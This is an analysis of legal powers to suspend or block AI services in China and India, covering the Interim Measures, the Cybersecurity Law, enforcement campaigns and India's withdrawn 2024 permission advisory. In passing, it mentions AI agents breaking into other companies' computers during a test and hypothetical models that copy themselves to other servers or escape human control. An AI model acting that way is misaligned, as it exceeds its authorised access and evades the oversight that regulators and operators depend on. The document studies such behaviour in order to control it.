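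China has built up its AI rules one type of service at a time. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces them from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to human-like chatbots in 2026. Ministries issue these rules, which rank below three statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore do not cover a chatbot offered only in Hong Kong. They also exempt organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without providing a service to the mainland public. According to *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), this exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use AI tools internally.

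The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines a "provider" as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API. Both a model's developer and a company that builds a chatbot on it can therefore be providers. It is less clear whether a developer that sells API access only to businesses serves "the public", but a regulator could argue that it does because those businesses' own customers are members of the public.

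### How Article 21 leads to suspension

If the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another statute or State Council regulation penalises a breach, the regulator must apply that penalty. Article 21's own sanctions apply only if none of these laws or regulations sets a penalty.

For such a breach, the regulator can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. It must order suspension if the company refuses or if "the circumstances are serious". The second condition lets the regulator suspend a service without waiting for a correction deadline to pass.

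The Measures do not define "serious" or set a minimum period for correction, a maximum length for a suspension, or criteria for lifting one. The order covers "the related services", so a regulator could presumably suspend an image generator and leave the same company's text chatbot running.

A ministerial rule may not be able to create this power. Where no statute or State Council regulation exists, China's Administrative Penalties Law allows a ministry to create warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but not heavier penalties such as ordering a company to stop business. The regulators could argue that suspension under Article 21 is a way to stop a continuing breach, not a penalty. That argument is plausible where a company has refused to fix a fault, but weaker where the fault has already been corrected. The European Commission's interim measures raise a similar problem, but it matters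 less in China because several statutes clearly authorise suspension.

### What the regulators removed from the 2023 draft

The CAC had published a harsher draft in April 2023. Article 20 of that draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), allowed regulators to suspend or terminate a service and required them to impose a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about US$1,500 to US$15,000) as well. The final text dropped termination and the fine. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes this as a move towards first guiding companies to correct their faults.

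Removing the power to terminate a service had a limited effect, because a suspension with no time limit can last as long as the regulator wants, and regulators can still close a service under other laws. The fine was too small to worry a large developer.

Changes to providers' duties probably did more to reduce the risk of suspension. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Every chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong, so on a strict reading every provider would have been in breach almost all the time, and a regulator could have chosen which to punish. The final Measures require only that providers take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. They also drop the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it repeating prohibited output.

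The draft required a security assessment before any public launch, while the final text requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. DigiChina's English version of the draft also covers research and development. The Chinese sentence can mean either research in general or only the development of products for public use. The exemption in the final text resolved this ambiguity.

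### Three duties that connect to suspension

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. The category is broad, since Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, along with "fake and harmful information".

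A provider that finds such content and leaves it up has clearly broken Article 14. Acting at once is a good defence but not a complete one, because Article 4 applies to the content itself and a regulator could treat a single bad output as a breach.

Article 14 also mentions suspension, but of one user's access rather than the whole service. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must act against that user, for example by limiting functions or closing the account.

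Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A general-purpose chatbot used by millions of people would be hard to exclude. The Cybersecurity Law has no penalty for failing to file an algorithm, so Article 21's own sanctions apply. The regulator can order the company to file, and suspend the service if it does not, without having to show that the chatbot has ever produced anything harmful.

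**Services from abroad.** Article 20 covers services that reach mainland users from outside and do not comply with Chinese law. The CAC notifies "the relevant organs", which use technical and other necessary measures against the service, in practice by blocking it. The threshold is lower than for suspending a domestic service, because Article 20 does not require a warning, an order to correct, a refusal or serious circumstances. The notice goes to bodies inside China that can cut access, and what it can require of an American developer is a separate question.

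### Heavier sanctions under other laws

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most important source of harsher sanctions. Its Article 69 penalises network operators that fail to stop or delete prohibited information, keep records of it or report it. "Network operator" includes anyone who provides services through a network, so it covers a chatbot company. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three levels of penalty:

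- For an ordinary breach, the regulator orders correction, issues a warning and public criticism, and may impose a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000.
- If the company refuses or the circumstances are serious, the fine is RMB 500,000 to 2 million. The regulator may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the company's permits or business licence.
- If the effects are "exceptionally severe", the fine is RMB 2 million to 10 million (up to roughly US$1.5 million), together with one of those stronger orders.

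According to Greenberg Traurig, before the amendment a regulator could fine a company only if it had ignored an order to correct or the circumstances were aggravated. The regulator can now fine at once, but at the middle level it can still suspend a service only after a refusal or in serious circumstances. At the top level, China Daily reports that services "may" be suspended or shut down. CSET's translation uses "may" at the level below but not at the top, so the regulator seems obliged to choose at least one of the stronger orders there.

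Article 69 applies imperfectly to chatbots because the duty in Article 49 to remove prohibited information concerns information "published by" a network operator's users, and a chatbot's answer is written by the model. The Interim Measures partly address this problem by making the provider responsible as the producer of the content, but they are a ministerial rule and cannot extend a statutory penalty. The regulator can more safely use Article 52, which lets it tell the operator to stop transmitting specific prohibited information. Article 69 penalises operators that fail to comply.

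The law punishes breaches of its security duties less severely than failure to remove banned political content, for which a company can lose its app. Under Article 61, an operator that protects its network badly or mishandles an incident faces only an order to correct the problem, a warning and a fine. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives the new maximum fine as RMB 2 million for ordinary operators and RMB 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure.

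The other two statutes allow suspension over the handling of data. Article 45 of the Data Security Law allows authorities to suspend the business or revoke the licence of a company that neglects its data protection duties and then refuses to correct the fault, or causes serious consequences such as a large leak. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows regulators to suspend or terminate an app that handles personal information unlawfully. In serious cases they can also suspend the company's business, have its licence revoked and fine it up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Article 66 resembles the GDPR powers that Italy used against ChatGPT and has the same limit.

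| Law | What the regulator must find | Strongest order against the service |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 21 | A breach that other laws do not penalise, plus refusal or serious circumstances | Suspension |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | Failure to deal with prohibited information, plus refusal or serious circumstances | Closure, loss of licence |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Poor network security or incident response | None; fines only |
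| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Neglected data security, plus refusal or serious consequences | Suspension of business, loss of licence |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Unlawful handling of personal information | Termination of the app; in serious cases, loss of licence |

### Can a dangerous capability be the trigger?

Under these provisions, a regulator can suspend a service only if the company has breached a duty. A model's ability to, for example, design a pathogen or escape human control is not sufficient grounds. Some binding rules come closer to addressing dangerous capabilities, but they either carry weaker sanctions or cover only certain kinds of AI.

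The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI in Article 20, which commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and "security supervision" but imposes no duty on companies.

Article 24 of the same law is more useful, because it requires providers of network products and services to act immediately when they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", and to tell users and the authorities. A regulator could argue that a model's tendency to break into other systems is one of those "other risks". A court might limit the phrase to flaws in the product's own security, since the words before it describe such flaws. Even on the broad reading, the penalty for failing to act is a fine.

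Article 29 prohibits supplying programs or tools "specifically used" for network intrusion. This would cover a model sold for hacking, but probably not a general-purpose model that is very good at it.

Officials can use some powers even if the operator has not broken the law. If a network has relatively significant security risks, Article 58 lets them summon the operator's head for an interview, and the operator must then make the changes they require. During a cybersecurity incident, Article 57 lets them require operators to take "necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading. Taking an AI service offline could be one of those measures, although the article doesn't mention it. Both articles concern network security, so they fit a model that is attacking computers much better than one that gives advice on making a toxin.

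#### Human-like chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI companions and similar services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that a provider that discovers "major safety risks" in its service must take action, such as restricting functions or suspending the service. This duty applies even without an earlier breach. If the provider ignores it, regulators can order changes and, after a refusal or in serious circumstances, make the provider stop the service and pay a fine.

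The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI interaction, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), include preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控) in a statement of general principle. But the rules are mainly about emotional dependence, self-harm and the protection of children and the elderly. They exclude work assistants, question-answering services and scientific research, where a frontier model's cyber or biological abilities would matter most.

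#### Ethics review of research

On 3 April 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which are the closest China comes to a binding rule on controllability. The measures impose obligations, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline". According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to matters such as life, health or public order. The organisation's own ethics committee or an outside service centre must review the work, normally within 30 days.

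Reviewers must consider whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether it is robust in extreme situations, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. Reviewers can suspend or end a project if the risks change. Some work also needs a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint. China Electronics News lists three categories of such work: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise or guide public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

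The power to suspend a project therefore exists, but it normally belongs to a committee inside the company that wants to finish the project. The committee can halt dangerous work before there is a product to withdraw, but it may hesitate to halt its employer's most valuable model. In May 2026 the government was still setting up a pilot scheme for these reviews in selected regions. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named discrimination and emotional dependence as the growing risks, not loss of control.

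#### Guidance without legal force

Chinese documents on AI safety discuss extreme risks more openly than the binding rules do. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical document *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* in 2024. Its general provisions advise providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, also covers loss of control.

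Neither document gives a regulator power to suspend a service, but they could influence a decision indirectly, because officials can use technical guidance when they judge a security assessment under Article 17. If a provider then failed to complete a proper assessment, the legal ground for suspension would be the breach of Article 17, whatever the officials' original concern.

### The power applied to the four cases

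If the provider of the hosted model in **Case A** is in mainland China, a regulator that finds a breach can order it to suspend the service there. If the provider is abroad, Article 20 allows the authorities to block the service. Neither power requires the regulator to show that the model is dangerous.

The Measures are much less effective for the downloaded weights in **Case B**. Publishing a file is not obviously a service that generates content for the public. But a company that runs the downloaded model as a chatbot for mainland users is a provider, and the regulator can suspend each service separately. A person who runs the model privately provides no service, so the Measures do not apply.

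Chinese law gives regulators a possible way to act against download sites, which Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not. Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law requires app download services to stop serving users they know are supplying malicious programs or prohibited information. Services that fail to do so face the penalties in Article 69, including closure. However, it is doubtful whether model weights count as application software, and a powerful model is not a malicious program merely because someone could misuse it.

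The Interim Measures expressly exempt the unreleased model in **Case C**, even if its capabilities are extreme. The ethics rules may apply because they cover research, and a review committee could suspend the project. If the model broke into other companies' computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the police could fine the developer up to RMB 1 million under Article 66 of the Cybersecurity Law, but only if they treated the intrusion as the company's own act. Officials could also demand emergency measures. The powers to suspend public services would not apply, because the model has not been released.

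Article 21 does not formally apply to the compliant but dangerous model in **Case D**, because there is no breach to correct. But a Chinese regulator would find a breach more easily than the European Commission would, because providers' duties in China are so broad. Article 4 prohibits "harmful information" and forbids providers to endanger other people's physical or mental health. A chatbot that had helped someone make a poison would probably violate both rules, even if its provider had carried out every required test.

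That argument applies only if the service has actually produced prohibited content or caused harm. Suppose outside researchers showed in a laboratory that the model could copy itself to other servers, but it had never done so for a customer. The service would have produced no prohibited content and harmed nobody. The regulator could summon the company, ask for a new assessment and press it to act, but would struggle to justify a suspension under the wording of Article 21.

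## How Chinese suspensions work in practice

Chinese regulators often stop AI services, but in the reported cases they seldom use the formal suspension in Article 21 of the Interim Measures. They more often tell a website to cut off a chatbot, have apps removed from stores, or give a company a deadline to fix a fault while its service stays online. In the cases below, they acted against websites, apps and app features, never against a model itself.

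### Two cases in Chongqing

In the first half of 2024, internet regulators in the city of Chongqing penalised four AI providers. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reports that three had offered generative AI illegally and one had spread illegal content.

One operator the regulators named was a studio in the Nanchuan district that ran more than ten websites giving users in China access to ChatGPT. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the local CAC branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable that access immediately, because the service had not undergone a safety assessment. The order cut some Chinese websites' access to a foreign model but did not affect the model itself.

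A December 2025 case in Rongchang district had a milder outcome. The operator of an AI website had not set up the required security and content-moderation systems, and its chatbot had generated prohibited material. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), which summarises the official statement, reports that regulators set a deadline for fixing the problems and formally warned the staff responsible, but it does not mention a suspension.

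Regulators thus treated the site whose chatbot had produced banned content more leniently than the one that had skipped an assessment. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. A company can improve a weak filter while its service is running, whereas a service that skipped a required pre-launch assessment should not have been online.

### The national campaigns of 2025 and 2026

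The CAC also runs regular nationwide campaigns called "Clear and Bright". One on AI began in late April 2025, and its targets included unregistered AI services and tutorials for apps that digitally undress people, the China Media Project reports. By June, regulators had removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content and dealt with over 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

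The second figure is less impressive than it looks. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai alone had about 2,700 AI agents taken down. These "agents" are often chatbot personas built on a larger company's platform. If the national total includes Shanghai's agents, they made up more than three-quarters of it, and the number of complete apps and websites was fairly small.

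The 2026 campaign was larger. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced on 30 April that the campaign would last four months and include checks on whether large models had registered. By 6 July, regulators had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. That is about 200 a day, too many for officials to have held a hearing on each. Regulators also removed nine open-source datasets, which were the closest thing to the downloaded weights in Case B that either campaign removed.

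In the second phase the CAC concentrated on disinformation, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that it had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September. "Dealt with" could mean a warning as well as a removal, so this number is not comparable with the 14,000. The examples the CAC published included platforms whose agents had sexually explicit profiles or dialogue, but none involved a dangerous capability such as hacking.

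The reports on the Chongqing cases and the two campaigns do not give the length of any shutdown or the conditions for ending it. An unregistered service would presumably have to register before resuming. The Nanchuan studio could not realistically have resumed its service, because OpenAI began blocking access to its API from mainland China on 9 July 2024.

### Filing before launch

Formal suspensions are rarer partly because regulators can stop a service before it has any users. Providers of widely used chatbots must file under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, while companies that build on another company's filed model need only a simpler local registration. In January and February 2026, 48 services were filed and 46 applications or functions were registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. May and June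 brought 120 filings and 68 registrations, and the total number of filed services reached 988, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026).

Despite its name, "filing" is in practice closer to licensing than to informing the regulator. Feng writes that the authorities must screen services before the public can use them, and ChinaTechNews calls the filed services "approved". Officials can stop a service they dislike by delaying its filing, and outsiders may never learn of it.

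An app store can remove a service solely because it launched without filing. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. 解 and 赵 (2023), in an analysis of the filing rules for the law firm Han Kun, quote the operator as saying that the apps lacked the permits required under China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, and that developers who wanted to offer them in China should take professional advice on complying.

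Store checks have become more systematic since then. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special review of AI registrations, and Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their vetting and now recheck apps already in their stores. Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but does not by itself disable copies already installed, so it resembles a withdrawal more than a recall.

Regulators usually treat established companies differently. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre publicly named 35 apps for collecting personal data illegally, including the well-known chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan (OECD, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, 2025). In April 2026 the CAC penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, all ByteDance products, for failing to label AI-generated content properly (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content*,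 2026). The measures included regulatory inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and the regulators punished the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026).

Officials can also summon a company's managers for a talk (*yuetan*). The managers learn what the regulator wants and can comply before it makes a formal decision. A large developer has good reason to agree quickly because it will need the same regulator's cooperation when it files its next service.

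### Human-like chatbots in July 2026

In July 2026 some of China's largest technology companies shut down popular features without any publicly reported order. The rules on human-like interaction services were due to take effect on 15 July. ByteDance announced that it would close custom agents on its chatbot Doubao that day. Alibaba's Qwen planned to remove its human-like agents on 10 July and further agent features on 15 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had made a similar change in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

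The companies closed a feature, not their chatbots or models. Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users, gave people time to export their conversations with their agents and set 15 October for permanently deleting the data.

The rules were very probably the main reason for the closures, since three competitors made the same change within a few weeks of the deadline. But "forces" in The Decoder's headline is too strong, because the rules prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors but allow them for adults. Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who thought the companies might also want to spend less on products with little commercial potential.

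The burden of compliance helps explain why closing the feature was attractive. A provider must assess a human-like service before launching it or adding functions to it, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must send the report to the provincial regulator, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the provider's premises if it has not done a proper assessment. App stores must check that these services have completed their assessments and filings, and refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules.

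Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue that the rules need better definitions and should state more clearly which companies they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. On a platform where users create thousands of personas, that distinction could determine who must assess each one.

The penalties follow those in Article 21 of the Interim Measures but add a milder form of suspension. Regulators can make a provider pause new registrations or other "related services" as soon as they order it to correct a fault (translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026).

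If regulators then order the provider to stop the service, they can add a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The maximum doubles if the breach has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for ByteDance, so the order to stop is the greater threat. Like the Interim Measures, the rules set no maximum length for the order and no criteria for lifting it.

### What a provider can do in reply

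Neither the Interim Measures nor the rules on human-like services have their own appeal procedure. A provider has to rely on three general statutes, which cover administrative penalties, reconsideration and litigation.

Before imposing any penalty, a regulator must tell the company the proposed penalty, the facts and the legal basis, and must consider the company's reply. For heavy penalties, including closure, loss of a licence or an order to stop business, the company can also demand a hearing. An official who did not investigate the case chairs it, and the regulator must base its decision on the hearing record. After the decision, the company can sue or ask for reconsideration, which is a review within the government.

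| Remedy | Deadline for the company | Who decides | Does it pause the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 5 working days after notice of the proposed penalty | The regulator | The penalty cannot be imposed until the hearing is over |
| Reconsideration | Normally 60 days after learning of the decision | Usually the local government; for the national CAC's own decisions, the CAC | Not automatically; the regulator or the reviewing body can pause it |
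| Suit in court | Normally 6 months after learning of the decision, or 15 days after a reconsideration decision | A court | Not automatically; the court can pause it to prevent irreparable loss if the public interest allows |

Reconsideration normally takes up to 60 days, which can be extended by 30, and a court of first instance normally has six months to rule. A chatbot that stays offline that long may lose most of its users even if its provider wins.

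The right to a hearing depends on whether suspension counts as a penalty. Regulators could argue that a suspension under Article 21 only stops a continuing breach, and so the company has no right to a hearing. If the company sued, it could challenge the rule itself only indirectly, because a Chinese court cannot annul a ministerial rule but can decline to follow one that conflicts with a statute.

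These remedies work best against a formal written decision, but regulators often act without issuing one. Courts may treat a summons as guidance, which companies cannot challenge. If an app disappears from a store, the developer's dispute is with the store unless the developer can show that officials ordered the removal. A company that shuts down a feature itself, as ByteDance did, has no decision to appeal. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions a company that contested a removal during the 2026 campaign, but their articles are based on the regulator's own announcements, which are unlikely to mention such a challenge.

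### Speed and its price

The Chinese system can work quickly. The Chongqing regulator ordered a website to cut off ChatGPT immediately, and three of the country's largest chatbots changed within about three months of the publication of new rules. The system is also flexible, because officials can ask for a better filter, a label or the closure of one feature and leave the rest of a service running. European authorities have to go through more formal steps to get the same result.

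Critics can reply that outsiders cannot check how regulators use this discretion. The CAC publishes totals and a few examples, but it often omits the names of the services, the evidence, and what operators must do to resume service. Companies cannot easily tell from such announcements what counts as "serious", and they have no earlier decisions to cite when they think officials have treated them unfairly.

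Both assessments are right, largely for the same reason. Informal action is quick because officials do not have to write a reasoned decision, and without one a company has little to contest. Fast action is best documented against small operators and single features. A regulator would probably need a formal order to take a leading model offline against its developer's wishes, and the developer would then be entitled to the procedures that informal methods avoid.

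## India's 2024 demand for permission before release, and its withdrawal

For two weeks in March 2024, India's government told internet companies to get its explicit permission before offering users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Requiring permission keeps a model unavailable until the authority acts, whereas the European and Chinese powers to withdraw or suspend leave it available until then. A slow regulator therefore delays the model's release rather than action against it. The company also has to show that its model is acceptable, while an authority withdrawing a model has to show that it is not. China's filing requirement for public chatbots works much like a permission requirement in practice, and some bills before the US Congress would require approval before deployment.

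Prior permission is most useful for open-weight models (Case B), because a recall comes too late for them. It is less useful in Case D, because a model can pass its review and prove dangerous later. A permission requirement also needs a test that a model can pass or fail, and India did not have one.

### Fifteen days in March

In late February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal code. Google said it had addressed the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

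On Friday 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory to online platforms. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to the Gemini answer and to the coming national elections. The timing supports both links, although the ministry's text mentions only the elections.

According to an unofficial transcript of MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), platforms could make "under-testing / unreliable" models available on the "Indian Internet" only with explicit government permission and a label warning of possible errors. Platforms also had to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and report within 15 days on what they had done. The ministry advised them to attach permanent identifying data to AI-generated content that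 could be used as misinformation.

The permission clause covered the "use" and "availability" of "unreliable" models with immediate effect, so chatbots already online would have needed permission, as would new releases. Read literally, it covered every large language model, because they all make mistakes.

The ministry warned of penalties only for breaking the Information Technology Act or the rules made under it, and neither mentions permission for AI models. The advisory set no penalty for a company that followed the Act and the rules but never asked for permission. The Federal's *Seek approval for deploying under-trial AI models*, a news agency report from 2 March, described the threat more broadly, as a warning of criminal action for non-compliance.

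Founders objected immediately. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW recounts. On 4 March, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY Advisory on AI Sparks Industry Debate* reports the same clarification. Chandrasekhar called the process an insurance policy for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them over untested products. He had told reporters that the advisory signalled the future of regulation. The senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that companies should not release a poorly tested model and apologise afterwards.

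These statements did not settle whom the demand covered, because the ministry had addressed "all intermediaries / platforms". IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that the minister's comments did not match the text, and that "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet" were undefined. The lawyer Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, adds that a minister's posts on X have no statutory effect. A start-up that relied on them would have had little protection if the ministry had changed its mind.

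On 15 March, the day before the companies' reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reports that the new version dropped both the permission requirement and the status report. Platforms could now offer under-tested models if they labelled them as possibly unreliable. The duties on unlawful content, bias, elections and identifying data remained.

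According to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight*, the ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight large intermediaries: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. Some of their owners also develop models, but OpenAI was not on the list.

### Could an advisory bind a model developer?

The Information Technology Act of 2000 regulates "intermediaries", which receive, store or transmit electronic records for someone else, or provide services for those records. Social networks, search engines and web hosts are typical examples. Section 79 gives them "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what other people post. To keep it, they must meet the due diligence duties in the government's 2021 intermediary rules, which mostly concern unlawful content.

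The ministry cited no provision that allowed it to require permission, and Tripathy argues that the Act contains none. The Quint also doubted that the Act gave the ministry the power to make the demand.

Section 79(2)(c) would have been the government's best argument, but a letter signed by a ministry official does not satisfy it. The section requires intermediaries to also observe "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe", and in the Act "prescribed" means prescribed by rules, which the government has to publish and lay before Parliament.

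The ministry could still rely on advisories that repeat existing duties. In February 2024 it told the upper house of Parliament that intermediaries would break the rules if they neglected the due diligence described in its December 2023 advisory (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Tripathy similarly holds that the revised March advisory may not bind anyone by itself but largely explains duties that do. This reasoning could not support the permission clause, because no rule required companies to test or register a model.

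Even if the demand had been valid, section 79 would not have allowed the ministry to switch off a model. An intermediary that loses safe harbour can stay online, but courts can hold it liable for users' content that is proven illegal. This liability is a serious threat to a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

The threat is weaker against a model developer, which may never have had safe harbour. Safe harbour covers third-party information, and Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* explains that it depends on the intermediary's limited role in the transmission. A chatbot composes its own answers, so a developer's argument that the user's prompt determines them would be strained.

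Tripathy nevertheless treats ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the advisory would have applied directly. The government has been more cautious, telling Parliament in July 2026 that a generative AI service's status depends on what the service does, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. A developer that only supplies its model to other companies is even less likely to be an intermediary. In Tripathy's view, the advisory would have affected such a developer mainly through contracts, as platforms asked it for warranties, audits and compensation if something went wrong.

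### Why the demand failed

Requiring permission without criteria for granting it was a poor response to the ministers' reasonable concern. A company that calls its own product unreliable still exposes the public to it, and India was weeks away from a general election. But Tripathy notes that India had no testing standard, recognised laboratories or application procedure, so even a willing company could not have known how to comply. Officials would have had complete discretion over which chatbots Indians could use, shortly after a minister had objected to a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

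Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, reads the reversal as a sign of an agile government. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, had called the original advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Both descriptions are fair. The demand was never a law, so the ministry could announce it without a parliamentary debate and drop it without a repeal.

The lack of a statute also limits the comparison with enacted powers. A company facing a request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act can dispute whether the Commission has met the conditions, but it cannot claim that the legislature never created the power. India's retreat is therefore weak evidence that the Commission or a Chinese regulator would give way under similar pressure. The episode did not test prior permission as a policy either, because there is no public record of the ministry approving or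 refusing any model.

### Blocking under section 69A

India does have a statutory power to cut off an AI service. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows the central government to block public access to online information if this is "necessary or expedient" in the interests of India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order. The government can also block material to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these interests. An intermediary that disobeys an order risks a fine, and the people responsible risk up to seven years in prison.

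Rules made in 2009 set the procedure. Normally a committee of officials from several ministries examines the request, and the intermediary or the person who posted the material gets at least 48 hours' notice to respond. In an emergency, the ministry's most senior civil servant can order the block without hearing anyone. The committee must then receive the case within 48 hours, and the order lapses if the ministry does not confirm it. A separate review committee of officials meets at least every two months to check that orders comply with the Act, and can set aside any that do not.

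In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court upheld section 69A, partly because the government must give written reasons that a company can challenge in court. Secrecy makes such challenges harder. In a letter of 30 November 2026, the ministry asked platforms to tell users about ordinary takedown notices. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* reports that the request does not cover section 69A orders, which have their own confidentiality requirements.

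| Instrument | What the government needs | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No statutory test | No penalty for ignoring the advisory itself |
| Takedown notice under the 2021 rules | A reasoned notice that particular content is unlawful | Loss of safe harbour for that content |
| Section 69A order | A threat to one of the listed national interests | A fine and up to seven years in prison |

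The government has used section 69A to block entire services. On 29 June 2020, after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border, it blocked 59 apps with links to China, including TikTok. It issued the order under the emergency procedure, heard from the companies afterwards and made the ban permanent in January 2021. It could presumably block a hosted chatbot (Case A) in the same way.

The law does not require the company to have broken any duty, so a compliant but dangerous model (Case D) is easier to block in India than under Article 21 of China's Interim Measures. The government would still have to connect the danger to an interest listed in the law. A model that helped users attack hospital networks could plausibly threaten public order or national security. A chatbot that gave individual users bad medical advice probably would not, because Indian courts require a threat to "public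 order" to involve more than ordinary harm to particular people.

The government could also block a page that hosts downloadable weights (Case B), but blocking would not affect existing copies or a model that its developer uses only internally (Case C).

### Restraint, then binding rules

In November 2025 the government published its AI Governance Guidelines, which favour voluntary measures and existing laws over a separate AI statute. They acknowledge that the Act's definition of an intermediary may not fit systems that generate content themselves. They do not revive the 2024 demand for permission before release. Mint's *Stiff new IT rules* describes the approach as "calibrated restraint".

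The closest thing to an approval process since then is a government AI group whose tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The group coordinates policy and does not license products, so "defer" is not a refusal of permission.

Grok soon tested this restraint. On 2 January 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, the ministry wrote to X about what it called serious failures to stop the chatbot from generating obscene and sexually explicit content. It gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken and warned that the company could lose safe harbour. About a week later, officials told the Indian press that X had admitted mistakes, blocked some 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

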